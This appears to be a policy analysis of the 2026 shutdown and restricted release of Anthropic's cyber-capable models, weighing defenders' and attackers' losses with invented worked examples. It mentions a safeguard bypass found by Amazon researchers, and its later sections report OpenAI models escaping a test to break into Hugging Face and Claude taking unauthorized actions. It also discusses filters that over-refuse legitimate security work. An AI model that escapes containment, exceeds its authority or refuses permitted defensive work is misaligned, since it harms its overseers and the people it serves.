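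The main reply to Saxe concerns people who are neither skilled nor well funded. Anthropic wrote in May that releasing a model like Mythos Preview without strong safeguards would make it "dramatically cheaper and easier for almost anyone in the world" to exploit flawed software. A release could therefore do harm by letting thousands of other people break into systems that expert teams can already break into. The Zero Energy runs give this reply some support, because the models needed no human help once they had started. However, AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and an experiment with beginners would be better evidence than these runs.

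Experts also disagree about whether attackers or defenders adopt AI faster. Saxe expects defenders to be more eager because they are already losing. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. Saxe wrote on 1 July, before attacks rose in the autumn, so the point that the "sky has not fallen" is somewhat weaker now.

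The conclusion can hold even if Saxe is wrong about some attackers. In the first case of the worked example, where g was 0.3 for both sides, the delay is worthwhile only if the attackers who would have used the closed model account for more than 26% of the potential harm. If the attackers' g is 0.9, as it might be for people whose only alternative for building exploits is an open-weight model, their total loss is 27 and the threshold falls to about 9%. If defenders also adopt immediately, and so lose 9, the threshold rises to 33%.

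## The June 2026 shutdown as a test

Saxe published that argument on 1 July 2026, the day Anthropic switched Fable 5 back on after an 18-day shutdown. The shutdown came closer than any other restriction that year to withholding a strong coding model from everyone, so it should give some idea of what defenders and attackers lose.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Fable 5 went on sale on Tuesday 9 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order against it to a conversation two days later, in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

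The Commerce Department then sent a letter at 5:21 that afternoon. It required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the order also covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and took both models offline for everyone by 10 pm.

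Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the administration must have known that this was the company's only option, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026). Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, went further, telling Stokel-Walker (2026) in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that the "real goal was to block use by everyone". Both were inferring a motive, but everyone did lose access.

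The government restored access to the models in stages. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June it cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions. The clearance also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), but Fable 5 remained under control. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added a new filter and promised closer cooperation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly explained the decision by saying that the government had made sure of Fable's "alignment" with US interests (quoted in Bove 2026).

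### Who lost which model

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) promised that all its other models would stay on. Different groups therefore lost different things:

| Group | What it lost | What it could still use | When access came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public customers | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 and rivals' models | 1 July |
| Approved US institutions | Mythos 5 | Public models and, for some, Mythos Preview | From 26 June |
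| Other Glasswing partners | Mythos 5 | Public models at least | After 30 June |
| Parts of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | Mythos 5 | Possibly Mythos Preview | Not reported |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | An offer of access | Public models | September |

About 200 organisations had been using Mythos Preview. Some of them kept their access, according to a Bloomberg report described in The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos confirmed that they kept theirs. Nobody has published how many others kept access, or how Anthropic decided who would.

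The shutdown came only three days after the partners got Mythos 5. Those that kept Mythos Preview went back to it and lost only what Mythos 5 had added. A partner that lost both had to use a model like Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. If its capability gain (g) was 0.5, it lost about one week's worth of findings in two weeks without Mythos. It could make up many of those in July, because the flaws were still there.

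The reports about the NSA are harder to reconcile. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) relies on two unnamed people, one of whom thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. Breaking Defense also reported that the shutdown was not believed to affect the NSA's copy of Mythos Preview. But an editor at The Economist, citing a US official, wrote that the agency's red teams had lost Mythos altogether because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. Red teams attack their own organisation's networks to find weaknesses. If the official was right, an order issued for national security interrupted some of the NSA's defensive testing.

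ENISA had never used the model. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the agency was still negotiating the terms of secure access in early June. After the order, ENISA learned that the offer no longer stood. It got Mythos 5 in September, when it already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to MLex. Techzine describes months of wrangling over the scope of ENISA's access, so the shutdown can't account for the whole delay.

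Techzine also reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations after 30 June. The interruption therefore lasted longer than 18 days for some foreign defenders. A commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objected that the order sorted people by nationality rather than by threat, so that it shut out a French or British defender of critical infrastructure but not an American cybercriminal.

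### The case for lifting the order

Two days after the order, a group led by Stamos published an open letter asking the government to reverse it. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reported more than 40 signatories that Sunday evening, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported nearly 150 soon afterwards. The signatories included senior security people from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Google.

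The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported. They said Amazon's researchers had only got Fable 5 to do secure code review, which GPT-5.5, Kimi and older Claude models could also do. They argued that nobody should call this an offensive capability, and that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without "any real risk to justify it". For future cases, they asked for rules made in the open and time for companies to fix problems, according to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026).

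Katie Moussouris, who also signed, had read the research, which Anthropic shared with her privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the research showed a model doing ordinary defensive work. Defenders need a model to repair a flaw, explain the repair and write a test that confirms it. She thought that removing this ability would make the model worse at repair, and that US export controls could not reach the foreign and open-weight models that had it or soon would.

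Moussouris had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between countries on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders.

Her prediction about the safeguards was partly right. She had thought a filter couldn't meaningfully block the reported method, but Anthropic trained one that blocks it more than 99% of the time. However, the filter also stops more harmless coding requests.

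### The government's side

*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises the administration's account, given by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Sacks said that Dario Amodei had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly". A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused (*They screwed us*, 2026).

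Sacks also pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He argued that a way around the barrier between the public and a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition. That is a fair complaint about Anthropic's publicity, but it doesn't settle what the bypass could do. As described earlier, weaker public models could identify the same flaws. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. It also says that testers from the Commerce Department's CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

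The administration was also worried about who had Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on The Washington Post, report that it had approved a list of 111 additional organisations and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. According to an Anthropic spokesperson quoted by Tom's Hardware, the White House never brought up Chinese access in the talks about Fable 5. If this worry prompted the order, restricting Mythos 5 alone would have addressed most of it.

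A better argument for the order concerns undiscovered bypasses. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic concedes that somebody will probably eventually find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of the model's dangerous skills. An attacker who had one in June would have lost access to those skills when the model went offline.

The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how likely this had to be. The shutdown lasted 0.59 months. Suppose a universal bypass would have given attackers a g of 0.5 from the first day, and that ordinary defenders had a g of 0.2. If v is 100 and c is 0.2 for both, the attackers' loss is 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.59 = 5.9.

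Defenders who adopt the model slowly lose far less. If their adoption rises by 5 percentage points a month and the shutdown delays it by 18 days, they lose the use they would have had in the last 18 days before 24 July, when Opus 5 arrived as a near-equivalent. Adoption would have averaged about 6% in those days, so their lost use is about 0.04 months, or roughly one day, and their loss is 0.16. On these invented numbers, a 3% chance that attackers had such a bypass would justify the shutdown. For defenders who had used Fable 5 from the first day, the loss is 2.4 and the required chance is 40%.

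But the same reasoning applies to other companies' models. The order didn't cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help with finding and patching flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. If attackers could get around Daybreak's safeguards as easily as Fable 5's, their g for Fable 5 was well below 0.5. A shutdown also removes the danger only while it lasts. Somebody could still find a universal bypass in July, although the new filter and further testing may have made that a little harder.

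The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground" because those export powers were not designed for AI systems that the public uses online. Freifeld (2026) reported that the Commerce Department did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority.

### Can the models be replaceable and the loss large?

Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the ban, thought the letter was no better. In flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, he names four signatories, including Moussouris and Saxe, who had also worked on an April paper from the Cloud Security Alliance. That paper warned of a "vulnerability storm" and treated AI-driven attacks as the new normal. By June, he writes, the same people were calling the same capability routine code review. He attributes the change to money, because fear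 of a model sells security products while a ban disrupts the business.

Many of the signatories work for companies that sell security, so the suspicion is reasonable. But the April paper was about Mythos Preview, which lacked safeguards comparable to those of Fable 5, the letter's main subject, so Ottenheimer is wrong to write that "the model is the same model". A person can also consistently believe that AI makes attacks much more dangerous and that removing one of several similar models won't help. Ottenheimer anticipates this defence and calls it misleading, because the April paper kept returning to a single company.

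Zack Korman, who co-founded the AI security company Embroidery, objected that the letter's statements "contradict each other" and that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway, because Glasswing was closed to them.

Korman has a point about the wording. If GPT-5.5 can do the same work, g is small, and both attackers and defenders lose little when the model goes offline. The small loss to attackers weakens the case for the ban. But if the signatories cite substitutes to show that the ban was pointless, they also have to count those substitutes when they describe the harm to defenders.

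Their conclusion can still be right. If attackers lose nothing, even a small loss to defenders makes the ban a mistake. The weaker claim, that the order did some harm and no good, would have been easier to defend, but it requires the attackers' loss to be almost zero. In the earlier worked example, a delay was still worthwhile when both sides had equally good substitutes, because attackers would have started using the model sooner.

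Edgard Capdevielle of the security company Nozomi Networks told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not." A company whose rules allow only Anthropic's models can't quickly switch to GPT-5.5, but it could switch to Opus 4.8, which its existing contract would usually cover.

Many customers who asked Fable 5 directly to search for vulnerabilities had already been getting Opus 4.8, because Fable 5's filters diverted such requests to it, so they lost nothing on those requests when Fable 5 was shut down. The signatories noted that these filters had been "a source of humor" among security people on launch day. They meant this as evidence that Fable 5 was safe, but it is also evidence that defenders lost little of their ability to find flaws. Stamos told Axios that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and ask for all its security bugs.

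Public customers did lose a better model for ordinary programming. Endor Labs' tests suggest that this matters, since Opus 4.8's working code was insecure more often than Fable 5's. In the invented example about new code, a six-week delay added 1,000 vulnerabilities, so 18 days would add about 430. That assumes Fable 5 would have written all the code. If it would have written only 6%, its share of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic after its return, the increase would be about 26.

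It is doubtful that "not uniquely good" also describes Mythos 5. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a forum post, cites AISI tests in which GPT-5.5 scored 71% on expert cybersecurity tasks and Mythos 69%, which is within the margin of error. But on the hardened browser engine in ExploitBench, Mythos Preview completed 18 exploits and GPT-5.5 one. Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model.

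The claim that defenders lost something important is therefore strongest for the model that the fewest defenders could use. Attackers had little access to that model either, apart from leaks and the suspected foreign connection. Stokel-Walker illustrates the possible harm with the 271 Firefox flaws Mozilla found and with Cloudflare's tests, but both companies had used Mythos Preview, so neither result shows what the public lost when it lost access to Fable 5.

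### An effect too small to see

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the shutdown's effect on scanning, patching or attacks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported complaints, but we can't infer from them how many flaws went unfixed. Traffic on Vercel's gateway shows that people stopped using Fable 5 and came back to it, but it doesn't measure the effect on security.

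Even a sizeable effect would be hard to find in public records. Open-source maintainers were patching about 100 of Anthropic's reported flaws a month, or about 59 in 18 days. If patches arrive independently of one another, chance alone will often move that count by 15 in either direction. VulnCheck added 495 entries to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of the year, or about 49 in 18 days, with random variation of about 14. In both cases, a change of less than roughly a quarter would be hard to distinguish from random variation. The real variation is probably larger, because patches and attacks tend to come in bursts.

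The shutdown's effects may also have appeared months later. A flaw that a defender failed to find in June might have reached the public record in September, and evidence of attacks on it might have emerged later still. Other things changed in the meantime, including the release of Opus 5 in July and the surge in AI-assisted attacks that began in September.

The shutdown was less than half as long as a planned six-week delay, and Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few companies had come to depend on it. But the shutdown came without warning, so companies had no time to prepare a substitute or finish the work they had started, and they didn't know when the model would return.

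Mythos 5's staggered return offers a better comparison than Fable 5's absence. More than 100 US institutions could use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, while some foreign partners had to wait longer. If the two groups were patching at similar rates before June, a difference in their rates over the summer would be some evidence of how much the model helped. A researcher would also need to know which organizations had kept access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic has not published a list of them.

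## How much of the loss selective access and guarded release avoid

A developer that fears misuse can use selective access or guarded release instead of switching a model off for everyone, which is what Anthropic did in June. The loss from withholding a model from everyone is therefore what defenders could have done with it under one of those arrangements, and the benefit is preventing what attackers could have done with it under the same arrangement.

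| | Who can search for flaws with it | Who can write patches with it | Who can write new code with it | What attackers can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld from everyone | The developer's staff | The developer's staff | The developer's staff | Nothing, unless they steal the model |
| Selective access | Vetted organisations | Vetted organisations | Vetted organisations | A stolen or misused account |
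| Guarded release | Hardly anyone | Anyone, with interruptions | Anyone, with few interruptions | Whatever gets past the filters |

### What 200 organisations can cover

Anthropic started Glasswing with about 50 organisations and announced about 150 more in June. The new group covers more than 15 countries and includes power, water and healthcare organisations, as well as companies whose code many others rely on. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced tools of this kind. Even if that means only 200,000, Glasswing's total of about 200 organisations is roughly 0.1% of them.

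That fraction understates how useful the programme is. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. When a browser maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected without using the model.

In the invented example of 100 companies from the discussion of slow adoption, the group loses 0.98 months of weighted use. The five fast software makers, whose products account for 60% of the protection at stake, bear 0.90 of those months. If the developer gives access to only those five, it avoids 92% of the loss, or about 99% after allowing for the makers' higher rate of turning findings into installed patches. The figure drops to 60% if the other 95 companies would have started on the first day and matched that rate.

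A real developer won't pick exactly the right five. A supplier's patches also don't fix software a bank wrote for itself, or a small open-source library that no partner has thought of scanning.

Attackers get little from selective access unless they can steal or misuse an account, as the group that reached Mythos Preview through a vendor did. This risk grows with the number of partners. If each partner has a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider in during a delay, the chance of at least one leak is 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. But a leaked account helps attackers as a whole much less than a public release would, because only one group has it and the developer can close it.

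### The objection that small defenders lose

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objects that "the little guy tends to lose" when companies or officials decide who gets a model. Glasswing favoured large, well-known firms, and many of the same names appeared among the vetted users of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Attackers can use open models without permission. R Street wants the market to decide who gets access. It argues that if a bank and an attacker have the same model, the bank should win because it can scan its own source code directly.

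That is an advantage for code that only the bank can see. But much of what a bank runs is open-source or comes from suppliers. Finding a flaw first also isn't enough if testing and installing the fix takes longer than building an exploit. In the game Landolt and colleagues modelled, giving both sides the stronger model lengthened the attacker's lead.

R Street's own evidence also suggests that the loss to small defenders is modest. R Street cites CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities, where Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%. If Mythos Preview solved everything that Opus 4.6 did, g is about 0.2. A small firm that can buy Opus 4.6 still has some defence. R Street itself relies on the quality of public models when it argues that restrictions don't stop attackers.

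The objection is an argument for open release over selective access, not for withholding a model from everyone. A small company has no access whether the model is withheld or released selectively, but under selective release its suppliers can send it better patches. The main exception is volunteer maintainers who get more reports but not the model.

OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, accepts both individuals and organisations. OpenAI reviews each application and considers, among other things, the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This criterion is a sensible way to find the people whose work protects the most systems, but it puts a town water utility with two IT staff at a disadvantage. In her July piece for Luta Security, Moussouris expects that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos.

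### Daybreak's two tiers

Vetting can also depend on the task. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer filters, for work like reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, for people permitted to build exploits or attack a system to test it.

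OpenAI measured how often each model completed requests for advanced techniques, such as chaining exploits together or getting round a login:

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue barely changes the result because GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refuses such requests after OpenAI removes the outer filters. Blue should help much more with everyday defence, which the table doesn't measure. For approved researchers who need these techniques, moving from GPT-5.5-Cyber to GPT-5.6-Cyber cut the share of blocked work from 43% to 5%.

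The two newest models differ more in which requests they refuse than in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, but GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the standard version of ExploitBench and scored higher than Cyber on finding flaws and writing reports about them. A defender who mainly reviews and patches code therefore loses little by having only Blue. Red mostly restores the ability to prove that an attack works. Because attackers find exploit-building hardest to replace, it is reasonable to restrict that ability more strictly.

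OpenAI similarly restricted access to Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reported that the public would get the model but only a small group of testers would get its most advanced security functions. OpenAI acknowledged that this would stop some businesses and agencies from doing legitimate work on their own security weaknesses.

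### Reaching hospitals and utilities

A defender who can't get an account may still be able to hire someone who has one. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme that includes Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. These firms can use the restricted models in their products and in work for customers, but they may not pass on access. One approved firm can protect many customers this way, provided the customers can pay and somebody makes the repairs.

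Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that this will happen fast enough by itself. In *Beyond Glasswing* (Lawfare, 2026), they support restricted access as a way to gain time, but argue that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for using that time to help the organisations that need it most. Hospitals, utilities and ports are a small, fragmented market, so security companies have little reason to build products for them. Ee and Kraprayoon want a government-backed programme to choose which defenders to help first, turn models into tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them. One existing example is a US health research programme spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems, with simulated hospitals for testing.

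Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, is less confident in restrictions, which it expects to become less effective as open-weight models improve. It wants CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to publish a catalogue of useful models and harnesses, both closed and open. It says a catalogue alone would produce "noise without signal" because many defenders have never judged a vulnerability report, so CISA should also supply training and worked examples.

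Most of what these two proposals would pay for, such as engineers, training and test systems, would help a hospital whether it had Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, so it would be useful during a delay. For a hospital that has never scanned its systems for vulnerabilities, this support probably matters more than the model does.

### What a false alarm costs

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough to give everyone Mythos-level skills, and that it knew of no other company that had. A week later it released Fable 5 with filters that gave up a good deal of precision. They divert many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin", so someone who finds a small gap usually reaches only more harmless material. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company was being "deliberately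 more conservative" at launch and expected fewer false alarms later.

To extend the earlier formula to filtering, let f be the share of legitimate requests that the filters divert to the weaker model. Because that model still answers them, the defender loses only the capability gain on those requests. The total loss is therefore f times the loss from withholding the model from everyone. If g is 0.2 and f is 0.3, the defender gives up 6% of the model's output.

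Let b be the share of the attackers' use that the filters stop. Guarded release is then better than withholding the model from everyone if

(1 − f) × defenders' loss > (1 − b) × attackers' loss

where both losses are those from withholding. In the first case of the worked example, the defenders' loss was 2.34 and the attackers' was 9. With f at 0.3, the filters have to stop at least 82% of the attackers' use. With f at 0.9, they have to stop 97%. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% can't stand in for b, because it covers only the technique in Amazon's report.

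Nobody has published f for legitimate security work. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, fewer than 5% of sessions, covers all kinds of use. If security work makes up less than 5% of sessions, the filters could interrupt every security session and still be consistent with that figure. On its support page, Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 and 5.1 to expect "high fallback rates" in routine cybersecurity tasks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across leading models. Neither source gives a number.

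The rate surely varies between jobs. As a guess, f might be 0.03 for writing new code, 0.3 for patching and 0.9 for finding flaws. If withholding the model would cause defenders equal losses in all three, guarded release avoids 59% of the total. It avoids 97% of the loss from less secure new code but only 10% of the loss from missed flaws, which is a reasonable mix for a team that already has more reports than it can handle.

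Even a low rate of false flags per request can interrupt long tasks. Fried reports that Astra's safeguards may wrongly flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the flagged action, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. If a filter wrongly flags one step in a hundred, a task with 100 steps has a 37% chance of finishing without interruption.

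Sometimes the defender can't wait. In July, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. According to Aspen Digital, when Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with commercial models, the safeguards blocked their requests, so they ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. An investigator has to show the model the attacker's code and commands, which a filter can easily misclassify as an attack. The workaround required both a model from another company and somewhere to run it.

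Like Moussouris, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173*, during the June shutdown, that no filter can separate repairing a vulnerability from revealing it. This is right about finding flaws through repair, but less convincing about building exploits, because a defender can often repair a flaw without asking for a working attack. Filters can therefore still withhold exploit building, the skill that is hardest for attackers to replace.

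Filters can also improve after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote its biology filter's rules to set out harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the filter. The filter now blocks far fewer harmless requests than it did at launch. Anthropic gives no rate here either, and security filters may be harder to improve, but customers could use Fable 5 during this work.

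### What Anthropic's November delay could buy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the industry to slow down enough to build safely. Besides the pause in general releases until the misuse classifiers improve, the essay also reports, as Johnson quotes it, that Anthropic limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring.

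Amodei had other reasons for the separate delay of at least six weeks to pretraining. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he wanted time to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. Release may slip by less than six weeks because smaller-scale research continues. Amodei expects this research to make up some of the lost time but "far from all" of it, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

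Outside defenders can also lose when a developer limits its own staff's use of the model, because the staff can do less repair work of the kind OpenAI did on the Linux kernel.

Better protection for the weights has a clearer benefit. A thief who copies them can run the model without filters, and Anthropic can't cut off their access, so one theft could undo both selective access and guarded release. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it is also moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier.

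If some of that work makes the filters more precise, defenders get part of their loss back later. Suppose they would use the model fully from its release until an equivalent arrives H months after the planned date. A delay of T months that cuts the false-alarm share from f₀ to f₁ leaves them better off if

(1 − f₁) × (H − T) > (1 − f₀) × H

If a filter diverts half of legitimate work (f₀ = 0.5) and the model stays ahead for six months (H), a six-week delay to improve the filter is worthwhile only if it brings false alarms below 33%. If H is 12 months, anything below 43% is enough. If H is three months, even a perfect filter only breaks even. If the filter already diverts only 5% of legitimate work, even a perfect one would make up for the delay only if the model stayed ahead for two and a half years.

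This calculation favors delay because it assumes that Anthropic can improve the filter only while the model is withheld from sale. Anthropic improved the biology filter while a model was on sale. If engineers can do the same work on this filter after release, defenders gain nothing by waiting for it.

The case for waiting then depends on how much attackers would gain from a release. In the first case of the worked example, releasing the model with a filter that stops only half of attackers' use would give them back 4.5 of the 9 they lose when it is withheld, more than the defenders' whole loss of 2.34. A general release would do net harm until the filter improved, so extra staff who get the filter ready a month sooner give defenders a month of use they would otherwise have lost.

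Something like this happened with Mythos. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei has said that Anthropic held it back for four months. In the last month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. The public then got a model that was good for ordinary programming but diverted most searches for flaws, so the wait made up for only part of the loss it caused.

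If the filters are no better in January, Anthropic will face the same choice it faced in November. Attackers and defenders will both have lost some weeks of use, and most of the old flaws will remain. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this kind of wasted time to China's "zero Covid" policy. Lockdowns kept the virus out for two years, but too few elderly people got vaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended.

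Amodei says that Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if its progress by January is not good enough, but the company will decide what counts as good enough. It used a firmer rule in an earlier reorganisation. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that teams moved to security work had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs. The equivalent for the pause in releases would be a target for f and another for b. If Anthropic published both and let outsiders test them, defenders would know which conditions had to be met before releases resumed.
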